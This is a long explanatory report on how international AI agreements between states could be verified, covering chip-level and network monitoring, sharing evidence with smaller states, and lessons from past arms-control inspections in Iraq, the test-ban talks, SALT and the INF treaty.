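The people who build and run a hidden site may be a better source of information. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, not counting many of the people who supplied or maintained the data centres. A secret project could use fewer people, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that AI systems will take over some of this work.

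### How the designs compare

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One layer uses features built into AI chips, two use separate devices, and three rely on people. The paper draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and has not been formally peer reviewed.

| Layer | What it could leak | How ready it is |
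|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Very little if they work; models and data if someone breaks them | Some chips have them, but they are probably not secure enough |
| Devices that read network traffic | The timing and amount of traffic; its content if a device is dishonest | Simple versions may be near; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with recomputation | Patterns of use; possibly data if readings are very detailed | Methods of analysis are unfinished |
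| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever an employee knows, if questions stray beyond the agreement | States could start soon; reliability is unclear |
| Interviews with staff | The same | States could start soon; reliability is unclear |
| National intelligence | Anything an agency can find | In use already; reliability is unclear |

The designs that leak the least information in theory are therefore the least ready. Replacing insecure chips could also be expensive. The RAND paper calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

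Separate devices avoid that expense because operators could attach them to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install such devices after only several months of concentrated work. The RAND paper is more cautious, because reading all the traffic between individual chips would mean redesigning some of the fastest hardware in the data centre. Traffic between servers is slower but could still fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, so a device would have to keep only samples. The two estimates are not fully comparable, because Harack and colleagues would monitor traffic between larger groups of chips. They also say that the cost and difficulty of doing this on a large scale are unknown.

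*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. One example is limiting the speed of a data centre's cables. Inspectors could confirm that each group of 128 chips had fast connections internally but only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but they could not efficiently join a large training run.

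Suppose that training a trillion-parameter model required each group to send 2 terabytes of updates in every exchange. Over a connection carrying 10 megabytes a second, one exchange would take more than two days. If a developer could compress the updates a hundredfold, the exchange would take about half an hour, so the limit on connection speed might have to become stricter as compression methods improved.

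Inspectors enforcing this limit would not need to see code, but they would spend time inside the building and learn how the operator had arranged its chips. Physical access makes verification possible sooner, but brings back some of the risk that sealed records were meant to remove. This trade-off may be worthwhile at a commercial site used to answer customers' questions, but much less so at a laboratory or a military site.

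The paper estimates that engineers could probably design and test a more ambitious device in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. The device would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Most of the other methods would need years of research, and the paper calls the mutually trusted computers needed for recomputation "a tall order".

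Researchers from China, the United States and Europe considered these questions together in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, three days before the date set for the second round of government talks. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, the scheme described above would use all three: inspectors for oversight, sealed records for proof, and the shared data centre as infrastructure.

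Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. The paper shows that researchers from the two countries can work on the problem together, though it doesn't commit either government to anything.

### Prototypes

Engineers have started to build parts of these systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that recomputes work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and uses devices to read the network traffic. It is also working on memory wipes and on analysing power use. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

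Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team is trying to defeat the equipment. It controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This test is closer to what a treaty would need than a demonstration in which everyone wants the system to work. Amodo's account describes both projects as under way and reports no detection rates or leaks for either.

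The RAND paper also reports a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic and the software organisation OpenMined, used confidential computing to run safety tests. The pilot is evidence that a company and a government body can use the technology when both want it to work, but not that it would withstand an attack by a rival's intelligence service.

A rack is also much smaller than a data centre. Amodo notes that some tools can check several kinds of claim while others suit only one, such as the claim that certain chips are used to answer questions, not to train models. It wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most.

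### Whether the secrets would survive a state's attack

The main objection is that nobody has shown this would work against a capable state. The RAND paper reports that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024, by Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia didn't design the confidential computing on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. An operator trying to forge records could attempt such attacks because it would have the chips in its own building.

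The designers largely accept this. Harack and colleagues say that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be secure against a serious attack by a capable state, and that making one secure would take years. They reply that verification can rely on simpler equipment than the AI chips themselves. Leading chips contain tens of billions of transistors, and no known method can examine all of them without destroying the chip. A device that only calculates codes could use older, simpler components that both sides could examine or make together. Whether a state would accept such components from its rival is a separate problem. Harack and colleagues would also publish the designs and pay outsiders to find faults.

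The designers also recommend using several methods at once. If a violator had to evade six methods, each with an independent 50% chance of detecting it, its chance of being caught would be about 98%. But each added method also increases the risk to secrets, because a spy needs only one that leaks. If each of the six had an independent 5% chance of exposing something important, the chance that at least one would do so is about 26%.

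Harack and colleagues acknowledge that verification opens new routes for attack, but argue that anything that could carry secrets out of a data centre can also provide evidence, and that the added scrutiny might make the site more secure. This seems plausible for a laboratory with weak security, but it would be harder to persuade an intelligence agency that already keeps its computers off every network.

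The monitored state could also ask for a delay. If the operator sealed its records immediately but revealed them to the shared data centre only six months later, a leak would expose older secrets. But the monitors might then discover a forbidden training run too late.

Pass-or-fail results would reduce one inequality between states, because a country with few AI engineers would receive the same answer as one with thousands, and neither would get much else to analyse. But a country with few experts in hardware security might be unable to tell whether the shared data centre was leaking its secrets or giving false passes to its rival.

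## The view that monitoring should be shared with states that lack it

A verification result is of little use to a country that can't tell whether the check was honest. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements leave the checking largely to the United States and China. Countries such as Chile or Kenya would have to rely on what those two governments reported, and one of the two might then ask them to help punish the other.

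Supporters of shared monitoring argue that a state that has to obey an agreement, or help enforce it, should be able to see the evidence. Governments accepted this in principle in 1988, when the UN Disarmament Commission adopted the rule that all states have equal rights to take part in verifying agreements to which they are parties. Experts from 25 countries repeated the rule in the United Nations report *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023). But an equal right is less useful to a state with no equipment, and a United Nations (1995) study acknowledged that states' abilities were very uneven.

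### The American claims about Iraq

On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and still trying to build nuclear ones. He played recordings of intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States and Britain wanted the Council to support a war. Six of its elected members (Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan) were undecided, and none had spy satellites to check the photographs.

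They did have the UN's inspectors, who had returned to Iraq the previous November. Powell had presented two of the photographs as evidence that Iraq was clearing out a weapons depot. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Council on 14 February that the two were taken several weeks apart and could just as easily show routine activity. Powell had also linked certain aluminium tubes to uranium enrichment. In March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets.

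The United States and Britain gave up seeking the Council's approval and invaded on 20 March. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The story about mobile laboratories had come largely from one Iraqi defector, who eventually admitted that he had made it up.

Many of the American officials involved probably believed what Powell said. This made little difference for Chile, since supporting a war because of an honest mistake would have been just as wrong as supporting one because of a lie.

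### How far to believe an accusation

Bayes's rule is a formula for working out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a third state thinks there is a probability *b* that a violation has happened. The monitoring state would report a real violation with probability *r*, and would make a false accusation with probability *f* if nothing had happened. After hearing an accusation, the third state should put the probability of a violation at

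*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The numerator is the chance that there was a violation and the monitor reported it. The denominator is the chance of any accusation, true or false.

The third state might begin by thinking a violation is 20% likely and that the monitor would report a real one 90% of the time. If the monitor would make a false accusation 5% of the time when there was no violation, an accusation should raise the third state's estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. If the monitor would do so 50% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40), or about 31%, even if the monitor's satellites are equally good in both cases.

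The third state can also learn something when the monitor doesn't accuse anyone.

| Monitor | Reports a real violation | Makes a false accusation | Belief after an accusation | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid and careful | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
| Quick to accuse | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Careful but secretive | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |

With a candid monitor, silence is very reassuring. With a secretive one, it barely changes the original 20%.

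A second opinion can help a great deal, even from a mediocre source. Suppose a monitor that is quick to accuse has reported a violation, and the third state now puts the probability of a violation at 31%. International inspectors then investigate. They would detect a real violation only 60% of the time, and would wrongly report one 5% of the time when there was none. If they report a violation, the third state's estimate rises to about 84%, and if they find nothing, it falls to about 16%. This only works if the inspectors collect their own evidence. If they repeat what the first monitor told them, the estimate should stay at 31%.

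In practice nobody knows *r* and *f*, so a government has to guess them from the monitor's record. It might use a higher *f* for American accusations against China than for American accusations against an ally. After 2003 many governments had reason to raise their estimate of *f* for American claims about weapons.

### Why an informed government may keep quiet

Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that the risk to secret sources often deters governments from exposing other states' violations. They give an example from outside arms control in *Secrets in Global Governance*. Prosecutors of war crimes in the former Yugoslavia often needed intelligence agencies' satellite photographs or intercepted messages to find mass graves and prove who had given orders.

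*The Disclosure Dilemma* proposes an international body that can study secret evidence and act on it without sharing it. Carnegie and Carson find that states gave the IAEA more intelligence after the agency became better at protecting what it received. Under an AI agreement, the United States could give an agency an intercepted message about a secret Chinese training run, and the agency could ask to visit the site without telling anyone why. A state without its own monitoring, such as Chile, would never see the message, but it would hear from inspectors who had visited the site.

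The cost is that the states with the most intelligence gain influence over the agency, because they choose which violations to tell it about.

A government may also keep quiet about a violation to avoid prompting more of them, even if publishing the evidence wouldn't expose its sources. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, model a state that enforces an agreement and discovers a violation that others don't know about. If it publishes the evidence, another state may break the agreement too, either because the violation threatens it or because it concludes that breaking the rules is common and carries little stigma.

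Suppose the United States discovers a violation by China that South Korea doesn't know about. In the model, the United States gains from each state that complies and loses a little if it hides evidence. In this example, the gain is 1 per state and the loss is 0.1. Hiding the evidence would yield 0.9, because only South Korea would comply. If publicity would make China stop, both states would comply and the United States would get 2. If China wouldn't stop and South Korea would respond with a forbidden project of its own, publicity would yield 0, so the United States would do better to hide the violation. If China wouldn't stop but South Korea would comply anyway, publicity would yield 1, slightly more than hiding the evidence.

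Declassified American documents support this account for nuclear weapons. Carnegie and Carson find that US leaders concealed other states' nuclear progress when they thought it was irreversible and likely to lead more states to seek nuclear weapons. Under an AI agreement, the United States would normally want to expose a Chinese violation, so it seems more likely to hide one by an ally.

South Korea can work out from this kind of silence that the United States might be hiding something, and become less confident in the agreement. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less freedom to choose what it reveals, such as an international organisation, could help in some conditions. Their model doesn't cover what happened in 2003, because they assume that the enforcing state needs evidence and so can't publicise a violation that never took place.

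### A satellite agency that nobody built

In 1978 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency at a special session of the UN General Assembly. UN experts later suggested that the agency start by interpreting pictures from other countries' satellites, then add ground stations to receive the data directly, and finally launch its own satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the best spy satellites, both opposed the plan, and the UN never set up the agency.

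Governments have since tried weaker versions. In 1990 a UN expert group suggested that states with satellites might offer their pictures to others. The United Nations study of 1995 describes how the United States went further and lent a U-2 spy plane, under full-time UN control, for the inspections in Iraq. Western European governments opened a joint centre in Spain in the early 1990s to interpret satellite pictures, and the European Union now runs it.

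Commercial satellites now provide much of what Giscard wanted, but a government that depends on another country's images can lose access to them. In March 2025, while Ukraine was at war, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images on a US government service.

### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 came closer to equal access. It provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world, which detect vibrations in the ground, sounds in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive material in the air. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna. Any state that has signed the treaty can get the raw measurements and the centre's analysis, so a Kenyan seismologist can check an American claim about an explosion against the records the centre used. The treaty leaves it to governments, rather than the centre, to judge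 whether a state is guilty of a violation.

The network was still unfinished when North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006, but it detected that test and all five since.

The monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has two weaknesses. The treaty is not in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, so no state can demand the on-site inspections it provides for. Several Russian stations also stopped sending data in August 2019, after an accident at a Russian missile test site released radiation. Russian officials pointed out that sending data was voluntary.

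The other weakness is that the network can miss very small explosions. In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not observing a complete halt to nuclear tests. The network had recorded nothing unusual and the United States published no evidence, so other governments again had to decide whether to believe an American official.

AI training is harder to monitor in this way because it produces no signal that a distant station could record. A nuclear explosion in North Korea shakes the ground under instruments in dozens of countries. Instruments for monitoring a training run, such as power meters and network devices, would have to be inside the data centre, where the host government could disconnect them.

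### Shared photographs under Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory at short notice to take photographs. Members can examine the cameras beforehand to check that they don't exceed an agreed resolution. After a flight, any member can buy copies of the pictures, even if it owns no suitable aircraft. The 34 members had made about 1,500 flights by 2020. A United Nations (2007) expert panel listed the treaty among the measures that had helped build confidence.

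The pictures were no better than good commercial satellite images, but all members had equal access to them and could be sure that nobody had altered them. A small state could also take part in the flights.

The United States left the treaty in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over some of its territory. Russia then asked the remaining members, most of them American allies, to guarantee in writing that they wouldn't pass pictures of Russia to Washington. It didn't get those guarantees and left in December 2021. The rule that made the treaty valuable to small states had become a problem for Russia, which couldn't control where the pictures went once many governments had them.

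### What became of the UN's recommendations

The UN has also tried to collect information for all its members. In 1990 its experts recommended a data bank on verification that any state could consult. By 1995, according to that year's UN study, only a few states had contributed, most of the contents were bibliographical, and members still couldn't get access. The reasons were cost, incompatible computer systems and the security of confidential information.

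For 1992, 92 states reported their imports and exports of major conventional weapons to an international arms trade register, covering an estimated 90% or more of actual transfers. The register is voluntary and has no inspections, but comparing a seller's figures with a buyer's can reveal gaps in the buyer's reporting. A similar register of AI chips could let states compare US export figures for Nvidia chips with Malaysia's import figures, without revealing what the chips compute.

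Later expert groups agreed on principles more easily than on equipment. The 2007 United Nations panel considered cooperative verification especially useful to states with few resources, but left the final judgement on compliance to states, not international bodies. In the 2023 group, some experts wanted to train and equip more countries to verify nuclear disarmament, arguing that equal participation would otherwise be a formality. Others replied that this had no practical value until there was a particular agreement to verify, an objection that also applies to AI agreements today.

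### An international AI agency

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would promote access to AI, share its benefits, and monitor whether countries follow agreed safeguards. Belfield suggests starting with joint tests of advanced models, building cooperation among national AI safety institutes, agreeing on safeguards, monitoring them, and only then trying audits and inspections of data centres.

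To encourage states to join, only those whose regulation of advanced AI met the agency's standards could import the best chips. This restriction is possible because few companies make those chips. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield expects the new institutions to take years or decades to build and says the plan would be less attractive if developers came to need much less compute.

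The safety institutes that Belfield lists belong to the United States, its allies, Singapore and the European Union. Most of these members have no leading AI developer, so the network would give them access to tests they couldn't easily run alone. But China was not a member, and Brazil might hesitate to believe an accusation against China from an agency that grew out of the network.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a simpler first step. A developer would notify its own government or an international body before training a very capable model. The company supplying the chips would check that it had done so before granting access to them. At first this would apply only to large training runs. The board considers the system technically feasible and hopes verification could provide a common source of information about AI that all sides would believe.

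What a state without its own monitoring can learn depends largely on who receives developers' notices of large training runs. If an American developer tells only Washington, Kenya learns nothing new. If it tells an international body, Kenya might at least learn how many large runs are under way and where. Where a developer owns its data centre, the company checking the notice would be the same one that sent it, so the check would not be independent.

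The board also mentions neutral data centres, built and guarded jointly, and tools built into chips, which could help where the parties can't agree on an outside inspector. It reports that experts disagree on whether such tools could work between states. The most optimistic expect to have them in production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think this is impossible.

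### Nuclear safeguards tool by tool

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks separately at 24 tools that the IAEA uses, discussing three in detail, and sets aside whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. The IAEA combines and cross-checks what a state declares, what inspectors find, and other information, including public sources and tips from other governments.

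One is a database of public information. The IAEA's software searches news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media twice a day and labels what it finds by country and facility. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the labels. Krawec rates a similar database for AI development highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer. It could cover chip shipments, patents and model releases.

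Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about exports of uranium concentrate, or report monthly when the rules require only annual reports. AI companies could similarly publish more about their compute and safety tests, but they would choose what to leave out.

Complete lists of the hardware in each data centre get a low rating because they would require an international body with the power to demand them. Krawec would keep the lists confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. A small state would then learn the international body's conclusion but not, for example, the number of chips at Colossus 2, although Epoch publishes an estimate of that number.

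The easiest tool to build therefore adds the least to what is already public. A free database would still save months of searching for a foreign ministry with two people working on AI. It could also make a false accusation easier to question.

### Arrangements among smaller AI powers

Smaller states could also begin by monitoring one another. Argentina and Brazil, neighbours that had both worked on nuclear technology outside full international safeguards, set up a joint agency in 1991 to account for each other's nuclear material. A later agreement brought in the IAEA, which draws its own conclusions while trying not to duplicate the joint agency's work. The arrangement gives two countries of modest means access to each other's sites, so neither has to ask a great power what its neighbour is doing.

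Two countries that host large data centres could inspect each other's chips and electricity records. They would gain experience of inspections and could later offer the results to a wider agency. But they would learn about each other and about foreign companies renting their chips, not about the main American and Chinese sites.

Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could train the most advanced models together in one large project. The allies would then learn about American training runs as partners. Countries outside the project would be no better informed, and China would probably see the project as the one most in need of monitoring.

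### More recipients, more leaks

The most obvious danger of sharing is that secrets will leak. If 50 governments received a report and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. Some governments would also pass the report on deliberately, as Russia feared would happen with pictures taken under the Open Skies Treaty.

Intelligence agencies worry about sharing even with a single international body. A proposal published by the Washington Institute to give the IAEA its own intelligence capability anticipates that some officials would object to sharing more because it could endanger their sources and methods. Sharing can also harm the body that receives the intelligence. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, describes how the IAEA's specialists had changed its safeguards system over a decade without explaining the changes to its members. Hibbs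 saw a leaked graph as a threat to the IAEA's credibility when it was relying more on outside information. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing is risky for agencies on both sides but considers it critical to effective verification.

Supporters can limit the damage from leaks by sharing different things with different people. All members could receive satellite pictures and chip import figures, since a leak would reveal little that was secret. Inspectors could see hardware lists, and a few cleared analysts could see intelligence reports. But each restriction means that small states must again trust someone else, in this case an agency with members from many countries. That is better than relying on Washington alone, but only if the agency can disagree with Washington.

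### Who supplies the staff and the evidence

An agency may find this difficult if the leading AI powers provide its experts and most of its information. Most people who know how to look for a hidden training run work for American or Chinese companies and governments. The IAEA had a similar problem around 2009, when nearly all the outside laboratories in its analytical network were in Western countries, although laboratories in Brazil and China had applied to join.

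A state can mislead an agency by choosing what to share, even if every item is true. Suppose the United States and China each commit two violations, and American intelligence knows about all four. If it reports only the Chinese ones, the agency's inspectors will confirm both and may conclude that only China is cheating. China could correct this by reporting the American violations, but its intelligence might not have found them. Smaller states would need the agency to visit some sites that no government had suggested, such as declared data centres chosen at random.

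The test-ban network handles the problem best, because any member can repeat the analysis from the raw data. An AI agency could publish raw chip import figures, but it could hardly publish a laboratory's training records. Mixed teams of inspectors, including some from countries with no stake in the dispute, would have to check those records instead. The UN's inspectors showed that this can work in 2003, when they publicly contradicted a great power, although they didn't stop the Iraq war.

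### What small states can offer in return

The United States and China have little reason to share information without getting something in return. Belfield's plan gives other countries a reason to join, but the states that control the chips decide who gets them. A country that needs American chips for its hospitals and universities cannot easily insist on seeing American training records.

A few smaller AI powers have more to bargain with. The Scientific Advisory Board says that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and South Korean firms make much of the memory the chips need. If these governments acted together, they could demand a place in any monitoring system in exchange for helping to track chips. But they also depend on the United States for trade or military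 protection, so they might not risk a dispute over access to information.

Countries that host data centres have a different kind of leverage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can avoid some controls by renting computing power in another country. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore leave a gap unless the countries where their companies rent chips cooperated. Malaysia could offer electricity records and inspections of its sites in Johor in return for the agency's findings about sites elsewhere. Malaysia would have less leverage if American and Chinese companies could easily move their work to a neighbour that asked for less, so host countries would do better to bargain together.

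Most countries have neither chip factories nor large data centres. They can refuse to support sanctions or military action until they have seen evidence, but a determined government can act without them, as the United States and Britain did in Iraq.

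## What inspectors learned in past arms control and what AI monitoring would reveal

Iraq also provides the most evidence for the suspicion that weapons inspectors are spies. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state refuses inspections that would help its rival too much in a conflict. Inspections seem to have rarely given such help, partly because governments have so rarely let inspectors in. Of the six cases below, only Iraq in the 1990s offers good evidence that a government used inspections to prepare an attack.

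### UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Its inspectors visited factories and military bases and watched other sites through video cameras. UNSCOM had few intelligence specialists of its own, so it borrowed people and equipment from governments.

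The inspectors had good reason to eavesdrop, because Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from them until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman point out that the office that hid the weapons also protected Saddam, so anyone who studied how it hid things could learn how it guarded him.

According to Time, the inspector Scott Ritter persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States then interpreted the recordings. In *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, Lynch (1999) cited American and UN sources who said the operation also helped track Saddam's movements.

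The United States ran a second operation without telling UNSCOM. Gellman (1999) reported that American agents worked inside the UN teams for three years to listen to the Iraqi military. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the technicians who installed UNSCOM's equipment hid antennas in it. The messages these picked up, between Iraqi commanders and their units, had nothing to do with banned weapons.

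In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Newspapers reported the next month that information on Saddam Hussein's security services, gathered through the UN weapons inspection commission (UNSCOM), had helped the United States choose targets. The Arms Control Association traced these reports to sources in the office of the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan.

The evidence for the eavesdropping is stronger than the evidence for the targeting. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had intercepted coded radio messages, but said it did so only to help UNSCOM and would not discuss the hidden antennas. The claim about targets depends on unnamed officials. Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that press accounts disagreed about which agencies had taken part and how. Ritter went further and claimed that CIA officers on an inspection team might have organised a coup attempt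 in 1996, but CBS News reported that he did not offer proof of everything he said.

Vest and Madsen thought the revelations destroyed UNSCOM. Inspections had already stopped by then, because the inspectors had left just before the bombing and Iraq had not let them back. But the revelations made it much harder to send the same organisation back, and the UN replaced it at the end of 1999. Inspectors did not return until November 2002. By then, according to Coe and Vaynman, American intelligence agencies had almost no direct evidence about Iraq's weapons and largely presumed that the programmes continued. If the spying did help the bombing, it gave the United States better targets for a four-day campaign but also contributed to the four-year absence of inspectors.

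Saddam seems to have genuinely feared inspections. Captured recordings show him and his officials discussing whether they would endanger the regime, and Iraq mostly obstructed visits to his palaces and security offices. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The great powers limited their largest warships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and again in London in 1930, without any inspections. They never agreed to limit their armies or air forces.

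A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard where spies and journalists could see it. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, expected to hear about any new one soon. It couldn't tell whether a ship was slightly over the treaty's weight limit, but it didn't think a small excess mattered. Governments would have watched each other's shipyards anyway, so the treaties exposed almost nothing new. The limits held until the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan abandoned them after political changes in both countries.

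Armies were harder to count because conscription let countries expand them quickly. Aircraft were also a problem because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with both problems. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and the British and French thought the supervision had worked.

Britain would not accept the same inspections. Its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty wrote in 1932 that this was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty to defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how little it could do to keep that promise. The United States similarly worried that Japanese inspectors would discover too much about its defences in the Philippines.

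So Britain wanted to hide weakness, partly from a friendly country. Since nobody inspected British depots, nobody can say how much harm inspections would have done. Coe and Vaynman also searched the records for evidence that governments had limited warships because they considered them offensive weapons, but found little. They give less attention to another difficulty that inspectors couldn't have settled, which is that France wanted Germany to stay weaker while Germany wanted equality.

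### Three test-ban inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, seismographs could detect an underground nuclear explosion but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Time's *world test ban chronology* records that in August 1960 Moscow offered three visits a year, when Washington was suggesting 20, and that it withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send spies.

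In December 1962, Khrushchev again offered two or three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already accepted two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that he and the Soviet official had talked without an interpreter. The United States later lowered its demand to seven.

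The two sides discussed the spying problem directly. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precaution against espionage while inspectors travelled to a site. The Soviet Union could presumably have flown them there in an aircraft with covered windows. Kennedy admitted that a tremor might occur beside a secret defence installation and called this a real problem, but he thought the two sides could find an arrangement.

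American analysts took the Soviet fear seriously in private. A 1963 paper written for the US arms control agency, which Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, concluded that Moscow worried mainly that inspectors might find targets, helping the United States destroy Soviet weapons in a first strike. The analysts thought that Soviet leaders also objected to any foreign authority operating on their territory.

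On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer completely, according to the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. Three weeks later the governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The United States began preparing larger underground tests the same month.

Fear of spying can explain why Khrushchev wanted few inspections, but it doesn't explain very well why he would accept three and not seven. If one visit could expose a missile base, three were already dangerous, and if the precautions against spying worked, seven should have been safe. Neither number would have made detection close to certain. If there were 100 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a secret test, inspectors who chose at random would have had a 3% chance of visiting it with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. They would have done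 better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Still, the two governments were mostly arguing about something other than detection. Khrushchev told Kennedy in January 1963 that he thought inspection unnecessary and was offering it only to get an agreement.

No inspector ever went, so the case tells us what a government feared and nothing about what the United States would have learned.

### SALT I and what satellites could count

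In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials had doubts too, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about the design of American warheads and the devices that help them get past defences.

Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers, and each side counted the other's launchers by satellite. The photographs showed silos and submarines, along with whatever else was in view, but each side would have taken them without the treaty. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites with making agreement possible.

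Satellites were part of the reason, but American ones had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, so officials had probably come to trust the pictures more. The Soviet Union had also caught up in weapons. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the freeze proposed in 1964 would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States, which was reason enough to refuse even without any fear of inspectors.

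Negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count them but could not count missiles or the warheads inside them. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing under a limit that both could verify. A cap on data centres could fail in much the same way if better algorithms made each one more productive.

### A sensor at a missile factory

Satellites weren't enough to monitor the intermediate-range missiles that the two sides discussed in the 1980s, because the missiles were small and their crews could move them at night on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded access to any missile-related site at any time. Moscow refused, believing that inspectors would look for the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons.

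Then American officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories, including stealth technology, radar and industrial methods. They began calling their own plan "Fruit Loops" because it could have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators settled on continuous monitoring of only one missile factory in each country, along with other, more limited inspections. The Soviet factory was hard to monitor because it made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20, though their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could measure the second stage while the missile stayed in its canister, so inspectors could tell which missile was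 leaving without learning much else about it. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

Soviet political leaders had also come to think that their generals were hiding incompetence more than military secrets. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, but the politicians outvoted him. By April 1987 Gorbachev was proposing inspections more intrusive than the Americans wanted, so the sensor can't have been the only reason for the agreement.

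The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. Soviet officials later complained that the sensor had recorded images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. This was minor compared with hidden antennas and didn't stop the inspections. The United States left the treaty in 2019 over its accusation that Russia had built a banned missile, not because either side had misused what inspectors saw.

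### Iran's accusations since 2025

The International Atomic Energy Agency had inspected Iran's nuclear sites for many years when Israel began bombing them on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, and the two countries attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026. Iranian officials say the agency's inspections helped the attackers.

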